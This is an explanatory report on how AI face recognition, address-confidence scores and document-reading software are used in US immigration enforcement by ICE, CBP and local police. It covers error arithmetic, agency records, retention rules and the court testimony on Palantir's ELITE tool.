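# AI-assisted identity checks in domestic military and immigration enforcement

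## How an AI-assisted identity check works

An identity check establishes or confirms who a person is. In immigration enforcement, officers usually then look up the person's legal status. Traditionally, officers checked identity by asking questions, reading documents and radioing a name to a colleague. In an AI-assisted check, software compares a face or fingerprint with stored records, reads the text on an identity card, or estimates where somebody lives. Immigration officers in the United States now run these checks from a phone on the street, and police in Britain and elsewhere use or test similar tools. An officer still makes the final decision, but it depends on several steps that the officer does not see, and an error in an early step carries through to the later ones.

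### The agencies and the word "paramilitary"

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the two main immigration agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects travellers at airports and land crossings, and its uniformed branch, the Border Patrol, guards the border between crossings. In 2025 and 2026, Border Patrol agents also stopped people in cities such as Chicago.

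State and local police do not ordinarily enforce civil immigration law. A 287(g) agreement, named after a section of the Immigration and Nationality Act, lets their officers carry out some federal immigration duties under ICE's supervision. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on an internal DHS document, that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies.

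Soldiers can also be involved. Each state organises its own National Guard, which consists mostly of part-time soldiers and can be commanded by either the governor or the president. What these soldiers may lawfully do in domestic policing is a separate question. Some countries have a gendarmerie, a police force with military status that works among civilians, such as France's Gendarmerie nationale or Italy's Carabinieri.

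The software works the same way whether or not ICE and the Border Patrol are considered paramilitary, which is disputed. Broadly, "paramilitary" means any armed police or border force with military-style organisation or equipment. People who apply the word to the two agencies point to their rifles, body armour, armoured vehicles and tactical units. Those who reject it reply that both are civilian law-enforcement agencies under a civilian department, and that in common speech a paramilitary is an armed group outside the law. They disagree partly because one side is describing equipment and the other legal status.

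### From the stop to the template

*ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, published by 404 Media, describes a video, apparently from Chicago, in which a Border Patrol agent and three other officers have stopped two young men on bicycles. The agent asks about ID, and one of the men, who is filming, replies that he was born in the United States. An agent who has no document to check such a claim against can photograph the person's face and use face recognition software to search for a name.

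ICE does not let people it stops decline the facial recognition scan, according to an internal DHS document cited in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

The new photo is called the probe. The National Physical Laboratory, in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), expects photos that British officers take by phone to be mostly good, in part because officers can ask for another if the first is poor. That seems reasonable when the person stands still and faces the camera, but less so when they are frightened, angry or turning away. The photo may also carry other data. The app that ICE plans to give local police attaches the location, so ICE can see where the encounter took place, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

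Software then converts the probe into a form it can compare. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes this process in detail. A detector finds the face in the picture and typically rotates, crops and resizes it. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labelled photos of many people so that pictures of the same person yield similar templates, despite changes in light, angle or age, and pictures of different people yield different ones. Finally, a comparator computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates.

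The image that enters the network is small, often 112 by 112 pixels. At that size, pores and hairs are no longer visible, and the moles and scars that could distinguish twins are often lost too. Human examiners prefer larger pictures that show these details, because a mark that appears in only one of the two photos can rule a person out.

Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, the National Academies explain, and one may run from 0 to 1 while another runs from 0 to 19,000. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 per cent chance that two photos show the same person. A low score is ambiguous because a blurred photo of the right person can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

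### Verification and identification

In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity, and software compares the probe with the one stored photo for that identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. The National Academies put the question as "Are you who you claim to be?" In identification, or one-to-many search, the person may not have claimed an identity, as when an officer scans a stranger on the street. Software compares the probe with a gallery, a collection of stored photos linked to names or other details, and the question becomes "Is this person known to us?"

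Galleries vary widely in size. At an airport, CBP can compare a traveller's photo with a gallery of the people it expects there that day, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). ICE's phone app, Mobile Fortify, searches 200 million images, according to user manuals that 404 Media described in *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The legal group Just Futures Law (2026) writes that the app apparently draws on photos from CBP's trusted-traveller programmes, whose members include many US citizens.

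Every additional photo in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person on the street. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency, gives the arithmetic. Let f be the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold in a single comparison, and let N be the number of photos in the gallery. When the right person is absent, the search correctly comes back empty only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. That happens with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false positive is

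1 − (1 − f)^N

The chance of a false positive is close to N × f when f is much smaller than 1/N. Suppose, for illustration, that f is one in a million. With 1,000 photos in the gallery, the chance of a false positive is about one in a thousand. With a million photos it is about 63 per cent, and with 200 million it is a near certainty. For the chance to be one in a thousand with 200 million photos, f would have to fall to one in 200 billion. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false positives, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*.

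The formula does not hold for every search algorithm. Most run N separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of those adjust their scores so that the chance of a false positive stays flat as the gallery grows. NIST's example of an algorithm that departs from the formula is one from the company NEC. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists NEC as the vendor CBP uses for the matching behind ICE's app. The app may not run the same version, but multiplying a one-to-one error rate by 200 million still wouldn't reliably give the app's error rate. Measuring that rate would require testing the app's actual algorithm with a comparable gallery.

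Who gets false positives also depends on who is in the gallery and whom officers choose to stop. A person whose group has more members in the gallery has more possible look-alikes there. A group that officers scan more often will get more false positives, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

According to the National Academies, the main source of false matches is a search for someone who has no photo in the gallery. Even a large gallery can have such gaps. An American teenager who has never applied for a passport may be missing, and so may a person who crossed the border without meeting an officer. Verification largely avoids the problem because the claimed identity comes with a photo, but a street search can't avoid it. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a second program as a partial remedy. The program uses the other stored photos of the top candidate to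 estimate whether that candidate is the right person or just the most similar-looking stranger. In experiments with four face matchers, the approach was workable, including on blurred and low-resolution probes.

### The threshold and the candidates

Some photo in the gallery will always be the most similar to the probe, even when the gallery has no photo of the person being checked. The software shows the officer a stored record as a candidate only if its similarity score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold can avoid both only when the scores for same-person and different-person pairs do not overlap, which can happen with good photos.

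Operators can also cap the number of candidates. For a search from an officer's phone, the National Physical Laboratory assumes a list of up to six, from which the officer picks one or none. For a search with a still image after a crime, it assumes up to 200, and more than one officer typically reviews the list. An officer making a street stop has little time and no second reviewer, but can look at the actual person, ask questions, or check for a scar.

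Criminal investigators often run searches with no similarity threshold, so the software returns the most similar photos even if none show the right person. This makes some sense for a detective who has weeks to rule people out, but in a street check the officer would see a stranger's record whenever the right one was missing. In its guidance, the US Department of Justice asks police to set a minimum threshold and override it only in exigent circumstances. It also asks agencies to weigh the risks of showing similarity scores to reviewers, since the scores may sway them.

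### The status lookup and the decision

DHS says ICE's app returns "possible matches" with biographic information. CBP operates the matching software, and ICE's officers see only the results. If the face search finds nothing, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those instead, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, which describes DHS's privacy paperwork.

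A match supplies a name and a file, and the person's legal status comes from the records behind that file. 404 Media reported that the officer may see a name, date of birth, nationality and "alien number" (the identifier that DHS assigns to noncitizens), and whether an immigration judge has ordered deportation. Because the phone shows all of this together, an officer can easily forget that the name comes from a comparison of two photos, while the status comes from paperwork, possibly years old, that somebody else entered.

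The officer then lets the person go, asks more questions or makes an arrest. How much the match should count in that decision is contested. The privacy group EPIC (2025), in a joint letter with other organisations, cited press reports that ICE agents may treat a match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. By contrast, according to the letter, CBP and the airport security agency TSA turn to federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. An app that CBP launched in 2025 for local police with 287(g) powers shows an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary. That gives officers little to help them notice a mistake.

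Police fingerprint checks show that a different design is possible. The San Francisco Police Department's *Mobile Fingerprint Identification (Mobile ID)* lists three answers: a hit, no record, and "Unable to Determine". The last means that the system found possible candidates, but their scores were too low to confirm a match without human review. If no answer arrives by the end of the field investigation, the officer must release the person.

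### False positives, false negatives and status errors

A false positive is a reported match between two different people. The officer then takes a stranger's file to be that of the person stopped. If the file contains a deportation order, the officer has an apparent reason for an arrest, and a truthful denial sounds like a lie. Even a false positive that the officer soon catches prolongs the stop. Some false positives do no visible harm and are rarely noticed, because the stranger's file is clean and the officer lets the person go.

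A false negative is a failure to match a person with their own stored photo. It may lead ICE to release someone it is looking for. If the person is a citizen or lawful resident without papers, the officer does not see the record that would have ended the stop, and may move on to fingerprints or further questions. An empty result is weak evidence, since it can also mean that the person was never in the gallery. Poor light can stop a scan before the search begins by leaving the software without a usable face. The Congressional Research Service mentions a Minnesota lawsuit claiming that ICE detained a US citizen after agents repeatedly tried to scan his face.

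A status error occurs when the check identifies the right person but their immigration or citizenship record is wrong or outdated. Better face matching does not prevent this. For example, a child with a green card can become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalises, but unless the family applies for proof, the child's immigration file may still list them as a noncitizen. EPIC cites a case in which ICE reportedly determined, wrongly, that a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity". If the biometric match was right, the fault lay in the status record or in how ICE read it. Status errors may be the hardest errors to dispute on the street, because the name, birth date and face all match.

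### Software before the stop and after the arrest

Other software affects whom officers scan. Before an operation, officers can decide which address to visit using an address confidence score, which estimates how likely it is that a particular person lives there. ICE also uses mapping tools to pick places where undocumented immigrants are statistically likely to be, according to reporting summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If the address is wrong, officers may scan people they were not looking for. DHS's privacy paperwork covers photographs of a target's "associates" as well as of the target.

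Officials check documents mainly during stops, but also at borders and in offices. Software can read the text on a card, test whether the card is genuine, or compare the holder's face with the printed photo, which is called verification. According to DHS, ICE's app reads text from photographs of identity documents to support further checks. A misread digit can therefore bring up the wrong file even if face matching makes no error, and a genuine card won't help the holder if the software classifies it as a forgery.

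Officials usually consult risk scores after an arrest. A risk score predicts conduct, such as whether a person will miss a hearing, and helps officials choose between detention and supervised release. It does not check whether the person was identified correctly. If officers have the wrong person's file, the score may reflect a stranger's arrests and missed hearings. The official who reads it may be working several days later and many miles from where the software first compared the person's face.

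## Face recognition in immigration enforcement: what agency documents show

Mobile Fortify is the best documented face recognition tool in American immigration enforcement, though DHS volunteered little of the documentation. Reporters obtained internal emails, user manuals and a Privacy Threshold Analysis, the short form DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy assessment. DHS later listed the app in its public inventory of AI uses. These documents are good evidence of what the agencies built and what they permit, but much weaker evidence of what officers do in the field. Rules permitting officers to scan faces also don't show how often the app's results are correct.

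### What the app is for

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app in June 2025, drawing on emails to staff of Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that deports people. According to one email, the app offered "real-time biometric identity verification capabilities" on an ordinary ICE phone, with no extra scanner. ICE told the branch to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

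Mobile Fortify searches one face against a very large gallery, which is identification. Verification checks a claimed name, and an officer who does not know who somebody is has no such name to check. DHS's own documents blur the two. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes a passage of the privacy analysis in which agents take photographs "to conduct identity verification during an ICE operation". The app's entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, *Mobile Fortify*, lists its purpose as "confirming individuals' identities in the field", in support of immigration enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims.

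The privacy analysis covers a target's associates as well as the target, although the phrase "verification during an operation" suggests that agents scan people whose names they already have, to confirm their identity. Stanley asks whether agents who pick out one person may then photograph everyone nearby, and the passages he quotes don't rule this out.

Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that DHS connects the app to President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 on immigration enforcement, and to an effort called "Fortify the Border" to find removable people inside the country. The article dates the app's privacy analysis form to February 2025, while EPIC dates the same form to 12 May 2025. Officers began using the app on 20 May, according to the inventory, so DHS completed the form either about three months or eight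 days before launch. The dates may differ because one is for drafting and the other for approval. Either way, WIRED found that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

### A scan, step by step

The officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP, which runs it through the Traveler Verification Service, the system that normally checks people's faces as they enter or leave the country. If the face search finds nothing, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips instead, and software searches for the prints in the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT). DHS's Office of Biometric Identity Management maintains IDENT, the largest biometric repository in the US government.

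The form presents the fingerprint search as a step to take when the face search finds no match. This second search reduces the harm from false negatives, because it gives the officer another chance to identify someone who is on file, but it does little about false positives. When the face search returns the wrong person's file, the officer already has a match, and the procedure doesn't prompt them to take the fingerprints that could contradict it, though they may be free to do so.

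CBP built the Traveler Verification Service for places where people queue, look at a camera and have usually booked a ticket in their own name, conditions that may all be absent in a street stop. The service does both one-to-one and one-to-many comparisons at the border, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A good record at the departure gate, where the gallery can be as small as one flight's passenger list, would therefore be weak evidence that the service can identify an unknown pedestrian.

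It is less clear what information the phone receives, because two parts of the privacy analysis are inconsistent. NPR (2025) found that one part lists a name, birth date, alien number, "possible citizenship status" and possible visa overstay. In another part, DHS states that ICE receives "limited biographic data" if the face matches a photo on the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", a list of targets, and nothing further if it does not. Biometric Update's account of the longer list also includes family relationships.

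On the narrow reading, Mobile Fortify returns information only about people on a hotlist. Scans of most people would return nothing even if the government has their photo, and a match would mean that ICE was already looking for that person. On the broad reading, the app can retrieve records on almost anyone who has travelled through an airport or applied for a visa. The broad reading has better support. As reported by 404 Media, the user manuals describe fields such as nationality and deportation orders without limiting them to people on the hotlist. Just Futures Law also points to reports that the app showed agents that a person was a US citizen, and a citizen would be unlikely to be on a list of deportation targets. Just Futures Law notes that DHS has not explained who is on the hotlist or how a person gets onto it.

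The manuals also mention a "Super Query", which a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes as a single search across several databases. The letter names CBP's Seizure and Apprehension Workflow as another database behind the app. According to EPIC, a Super Query can return records on people, vehicles, aircraft, boats, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. A search that starts with a face can therefore return many records that have nothing to do with immigration status. Stanley quotes the manual's statement that the data broker LexisNexis is "currently" not supported, and takes this as a strong sign that somebody planned to add it.

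DHS describes the results as "possible matches" in its inventory and heads the citizenship field "possible" in its privacy analysis. ICE officials have reportedly been far less cautious in conversation. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said they had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of status, one that lets an officer disregard even a birth certificate. Stanley calls that practice irresponsible "if true", a fair qualification because Thompson was recounting what officials told the committee, not quoting a written rule. If ICE has written instructions on how much weight a match should carry, they would matter more than anything in the manuals.

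### No way to decline, and fifteen years of storage

People cannot decline the scan, and officers give them no privacy notice when taking the photograph. Their only warning is seeing a phone pointed at their face. That warning may also disappear, since ICE plans to develop its own smartglasses to supplement the app, according to Cox.

The phone stores nothing, but CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, along with the location where the officer took it. It stores these records in the Automated Targeting System, which it uses to screen people crossing the border. The DHS wording that Stanley quotes expressly includes "non-match photographs" and photographs of citizens and lawful permanent residents among the records kept. Just Futures Law counts children among the people ICE can scan, so CBP would keep a photograph taken at age 12 until the person was 27.

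At airports, CBP and the airport security agency TSA promise to delete the photos their face recognition cameras take of US citizens, though Stanley warns that the promise rests only on internal policy. If a citizen flies home from Toronto and ICE later scans their face on the street, the airport photo could be deleted on the agencies' normal schedule, while the street photo could be kept into the 2040s.

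The amount of stored material is growing quickly. In February 2026, WIRED reported 100,000 uses. By June, Cox had reported more than 200,000, a figure that people at a border security conference attributed to Matthew Elliston, an ICE official who spoke there. If both numbers are right, the second hundred thousand took about half as long as the first. Both figures count uses rather than people, since officers can scan one person several times.

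ICE has since defended keeping such records in general terms. In a letter to Congress dated 21 April 2026, its then acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that information about people whom officers do not arrest or detain "is treated as an official government record". The passage, published in NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), covers information from all kinds of encounters and mentions no shorter retention period for people who turn out to be of no interest to ICE.

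It is unclear whether a stored street photo can become part of the gallery. According to Biometric Update, DHS describes the retained photos as part of the Traveler Verification Service's "holdings" in the form for the local police app. That might mean only that CBP stores them on the same system. But if CBP searches them later, one misidentification could lead to another, because a photo filed under the wrong name would closely match the person it shows the next time an officer scanned them.

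### Counting the photos

Press reports give several sizes for the gallery, from 200 million to 1.2 billion, and the numbers count different things.

The 2025 user manuals put the number of images Mobile Fortify can search at 200 million. The form for the local police app lists 250 million DHS records and State Department visa records in parts of the Traveler Verification Service. A record may not correspond to a single image, but the two figures are close enough that they could describe roughly the same collection at different dates, or slightly different selections from it.

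IDENT holds records on more than 270 million people, according to Stanley. This figure should not be added to the others because it counts people instead of images, and because the fingerprint search uses IDENT. The largest figure, 1.2 billion face images, appears in a secondhand account, The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*. That figure covers DHS databases including IDENT and the Traveler Verification Service, and no public DHS document confirms it. It is at least arithmetically plausible, since 1.2 billion images of 270 million people would be four to five each, and anyone who has renewed a visa or crossed the border a few times will have that many on file.

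The risk of false positives depends on how many images the software actually compares with the probe. By the simple formula, a gallery of 250 million images instead of 200 million would raise the expected number of false matches by only a quarter, while a gallery of 1.2 billion would raise it sixfold. If a search covered only the hotlist, the gallery and the expected number of false matches might both be thousands of times smaller. The contradiction in the privacy analysis about what a match returns, which DHS could resolve in a sentence, therefore matters for accuracy as well as privacy.

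### NEC and the missing tests

DHS first confirmed in January 2026 that the matching software comes from NEC, a Japanese technology company that sells face recognition under the name NeoFace. The inventory lists the app twice, once for CBP and once for ICE, as FedScoop noted. According to the ICE entry, ICE uses the matching models through CBP and "does not contract directly with NEC". The entry gives no contract date or price. It also doesn't name the algorithm version, which an outsider would need to find the right laboratory result.

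ICE says in that entry that it did not train, test or evaluate the models. Leaving that work to CBP is defensible if CBP tested them for the way ICE uses them, on hurried phone pictures of people who may not be in the gallery. In January 2026, eight months after launch, DHS still listed ICE's pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process were also unfinished. CBP may have tested the software for airports, but ICE officers were relying on the app before their agency had finished checking it for their own purpose.

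The White House budget office had told agencies to complete these safeguards for high-impact systems by 3 April 2026 or safely discontinue the systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that DHS had filled in most of the safeguard sections when it updated the inventory in July, but the article did not single out Mobile Fortify. A completed field shows that an official entered an answer, but not the test, the sample or the error rate.

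The inventory isn't always reliable about simpler facts either. In the July update, ICE moved a translation tool from "pre-deployment" to "deployed" and gave June 2025 as its starting date, so the tool had been running for a year before the public list showed it as deployed. Because the list can be this late, a tool's absence from it is poor evidence that ICE does not use the tool.

Biometric Update points out that the DHS inventory lists traveller checks, vetting systems and the app separately, and does not describe how data moves between them. Some entries cover systems that use operational data to assess matching performance. That data may include photos from street stops, though the inventory does not establish that it does. Using those photos could help CBP learn how well the software works in bad light or when heads are turned, but only if somebody first established who the people in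 them were. A test that treats the app's own matches as correct would make the software look more accurate than it is.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. Nothing in the manuals or the inventory would have led a reader to expect this.

### The versions for local police

On 4 November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched Mobile Identify, a face-scanning app for local officers working under 287(g) agreements. The app was in Google's app store only briefly. In June 2026, Cox published a second Privacy Threshold Analysis, for the ICE Task Force Module. He had obtained it through a public records request to CBP.

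A local officer who uses the module photographs a face, and the app sends the picture and its location to CBP. The officer then receives a text message with either an instruction to "not detain or arrest under ICE jurisdiction" or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The local officer's phone therefore shows far less personal data than an ICE officer's does. The code also allows for a second check, because an ICE employee who looks at the file and asks the officer a few questions might notice, for example, that the man in the file is twenty years older than the man stopped. Whether the employee does so depends on training and workload, and the form contains little information about either.

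Biometric Update believes this app is Mobile Fortify, but Cox thinks it is Mobile Identify under another name. He seems to be right, because Mobile Identify gave the same two kinds of instruction, whereas Mobile Fortify shows the officer a personal file. The form may have added to the confusion. In one passage, an officer submits only a face image and data such as location, but another passage refers to checking photographs and fingerprints against a "targeting hotlist". The second passage looks like text carried over from the earlier form for Mobile Fortify, though only DHS could confirm this.

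DHS says officers are to use the app to verify the identity of an operation's target and, "if warranted", determine immigration status. But it also writes that these officers "do not know an individual's citizenship when first encountered", and accepts that they may photograph US citizens. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR it is unclear whether an officer needs some prior suspicion before using the app, or may walk around photographing whoever passes. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that DHS declined to explain how officers use it, but said ICE wants its local partners to have the tools to support its deportation mission.

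Up to about 1,300 agencies could receive the app. Cox counted 1,220 agencies in the 287(g) programme on ICE's website. NPR gives a higher figure, around 1,300, for the Task Force Model alone, the part of the programme that lets local police make immigration arrests during routine duties. The counts must therefore differ in date or method. One likely cause is that some agencies hold more than one agreement. Biometric Update reported more than 1,300 agreements across more than 1,100 agencies in early 2026.

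No police agency is publicly known to have the app. Despite its headline, NPR's article names no police department that uses it. NPR infers that some do from the launch date on the form, 24 September 2025. That date is weak evidence, because the ICE Privacy Office approved the form a day later, when the form still described the project as in development, and Mobile Identify came to light only in November. Just Futures Law could not say in February 2026 whether any department was using it, and Cox wrote in June that it was unclear when, or if, DHS would roll it out. Even so, local officers may well have the app by now, for instance through a private download link.

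ICE's privacy office judged the existing paperwork "sufficient currently", and its approval lasts three years unless the app's collection or use of personal data changes. ICE could therefore still give the app to every eligible department before September 2028 without writing a new assessment. CBP would store the resulting photos for 15 years, whether or not they produce a match, on the same terms as ICE's own photos.

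### Clearview, iris scans and one search for all of DHS

Mobile Fortify depends on government photos, whereas Clearview AI, an American company, sells searches of pictures it copied from the internet without asking the people in them. Its sources include Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and the payment service Venmo. The company claims to have more than 70 billion photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists an ICE contract with Clearview under the date 9 September 2025.

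Clearview could help ICE identify people the government has never photographed, such as someone who crossed the border unseen but has a social media account. It is a poor substitute for an immigration status check because a picture from a website comes with whatever name the poster chose and no immigration record. Clearview also claims a collection about 350 times the size of the 200 million images described in Mobile Fortify's manuals, which adds to the risk of false positives.

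On 6 August 2025, ICE also gave notice that it intended to buy an iris-scanning app and database from a single supplier, without competition. The notice does not prove that officers carry the scanner. An iris scan compares the pattern in the coloured ring around the pupil. The database is as important as the scanner, because a scan can identify only people whose irises are already on file, and far fewer people have had their eyes scanned than have had a passport photo taken. IDENT already contains some iris scans.

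The most ambitious plan would combine these collections. In February 2026 WIRED reported that DHS wants a single system to compare faces, fingerprints, iris scans and other identifiers from across its agencies, in support of "watch-listing, detention, or removal operations", as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes it. The obstacle is largely technical, because one face recognition program cannot read another's templates. DHS would have to convert its old records to a common format, run the stored photos through a new algorithm, or write software that translates between systems. Running the photos again is the cleanest option, but it only works if each agency kept the original images and they are good enough to use.

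DHS also wants the system to handle identity checks and investigative searches, which need different thresholds. One system can serve both if DHS sets separate rules for each. Otherwise, an officer on the street could receive the long list of weak candidates that suits a detective.

Two later projects suggest that ICE is already building connections of its own. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*, reported that in September 2026 ICE was planning ERO ONE, a network of analysts that would cost more than $100 million. The network would link field offices with national centres that process identity queries, including biometric ones. In October, Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reported that ICE was connecting the data of its deportation and investigative branches and had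 deployed 12 AI applications. Faster links would carry a wrong match or an outdated status record to more offices. The analysts could catch these errors by comparing the photos themselves and checking the file before an arrest, provided that ICE gives them that job and the officer on the street waits for the reply.

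## Address scores, risk scores and document checks: what records and user guides show

Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE, is the best documented tool for deciding where officers should go before they scan anyone's face. Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining large collections of records, makes it for ICE. Public knowledge of ELITE comes from a leaked user guide, an officer's sworn testimony in Oregon and a short entry in DHS's AI inventory. The inventory describes a much more modest tool than the guide and the testimony do.

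### ELITE: a map of people and a score for each address

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the ELITE tool in January 2026, and the outlet published a retyped copy of its user guide later that month in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. ELITE shows officers a map of possible targets. Selecting one opens a dossier with the person's name, date of birth, alien number and photograph, according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*. The dossier also gives an address confidence score from 0 to 100, which rates how likely the person is to be at the address now. Officers can select one person or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to get every listed person inside it, and they can filter the results by criminal history, location and other categories.

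The leaked material lists the Department of Health and Human Services as one source of addresses. Other reported sources are US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, and CLEAR, a commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells. Reporters often specifically name Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That is a reasonable inference, because the health department runs Medicaid and *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) describes an agreement that would let ICE receive personal data on nearly 80 million patients. It is unknown how many of those records have reached the map.

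Medicaid data can help ICE find someone it is already looking for, but is of little use for identifying new targets. KFF, a health research group that Bove quotes, doubts that anyone could use the data to pick out people without lawful status. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to pooling the data at all, because patients gave their addresses to get medical care.

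ELITE also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find addresses in rap sheets and warrants. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, gives 7 June 2025 as the starting date. Language models suit this job because courts and police forces lay out their documents in many different ways. But a model can copy a house number wrongly, or pick up the address of a victim or relative named in the same document. The entry gives no error rate for the extraction and does not mention the confidence score.

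### A good address for the wrong reason

An address confidence score does not indicate whether ICE can legally deport the person. The most settled people may well get the highest scores. A woman who became a citizen ten years ago and has kept the same flat, doctor and employer leaves a longer, more consistent trail of records than a man with a deportation order who moves every few months.

This matters more because the map isn't limited to people with deportation orders. Officers in Oregon testified that it plots people with an "immigration nexus", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The term can mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it can cover people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking",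 "not accurate". This is an officer's impression and can't be converted into an error rate, but the officer works for the agency and was testifying under oath.

Old addresses are an obvious source of error. Suppose police arrest a man in 2021 and record his address, and he moves in 2023. His rap sheet still shows the old address. If he never told his clinic that he moved, ELITE may have two matching sources that are both wrong. Officers who go to that address in 2026 meet a family who have never heard of him and who may then have to prove who they are. Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said in January 2026 that officers on a targeted operation may ask the people around a target to identify themselves.

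Even accurate scores would send officers to many wrong addresses. If ELITE gave 1,000 addresses a score of 80, and that score meant an 80 per cent chance that the target lived there, about 200 of the addresses would be wrong. ICE could check whether 80 does mean 80 per cent by recording whom officers find at each address, but it would have to record failed visits as carefully as arrests.

### Choosing an area

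A deportation officer identified in the court records as JB described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps". 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* quotes him as saying that officers go to "a more dense population" and would skip a house with a single pin and a 10 per cent likelihood.

It is sensible to skip weak leads individually, but they can add up when officers look for density. Thirty people with a score of 10 in one apartment complex amount to three expected targets, while two people with a score of 90 on a quiet road amount to 1.8. An officer who goes by the expected number would choose the complex, although no single lead there is worth a visit. The operation would then take place among hundreds of other residents, who may not be on the map.

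An operation in the Oregon town of Woodburn fits this pattern, although the evidence does not show that ELITE picked the site. ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". One officer called it "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal history or an immigration nexus. Officers then followed a van whose registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. Like an old address, a vehicle registration can lead officers to the wrong person, because someone else may be using the van. Kasubhai concluded that the officers had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there. His ruling is preliminary, and the government appealed it in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

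Biometric Update argues that ELITE suits area-wide operations because a judge would not issue a warrant to enter a home based on a probability score. Officers can instead wait on pavements and in car parks, where they need less legal authority. The map-drawing feature in the guide is consistent with this explanation, but Biometric Update inferred the motive.

### What ICE says in ELITE's favour

ICE mainly argues that using software to extract addresses from criminal records saves time. It says the addresses are hard to read and slow to copy by hand, so the software gives officers better leads sooner. ICE adds that officers review the leads before acting and base arrests on a full investigation.

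For that reason, ICE decided that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that the White House budget office applies that label when a system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. ICE's reasoning is plausible for a program that only copies addresses out of warrants, but much less convincing for the map in the user guide, which JB said officers use to decide where to go. Because ELITE lacks the label, its inventory entry contains none of the answers about testing, monitoring and appeals that DHS gives for high-impact tools.

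### ImmigrationOS

ELITE appears to be part of a larger Palantir project. In April 2025, ICE awarded Palantir $30 million, without competition, to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. ICE renewed the contract in September, bringing the total to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). Procurement records describe a system for choosing and arresting people according to ICE's priorities, speeding up deportations, and tracking in "near real-time" who leaves voluntarily.

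According to an internal Palantir page, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, the company's engineers began with a three-week trial to show agents the location and criminal record of people who already had a final order of removal. ICE then extended the work to tracking voluntary departures and planning the logistics of detention and deportation. The trial covered a much narrower group than the "immigration nexus" that officers later described in Oregon.

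The two products are probably linked, though the link is partly inferred. Both seem to fall under the same long-running Palantir contract, and ELITE went live eight weeks after the April award. Biometric Update describes how ICE's databases may feed the map, but it qualifies the key step with "appears to".

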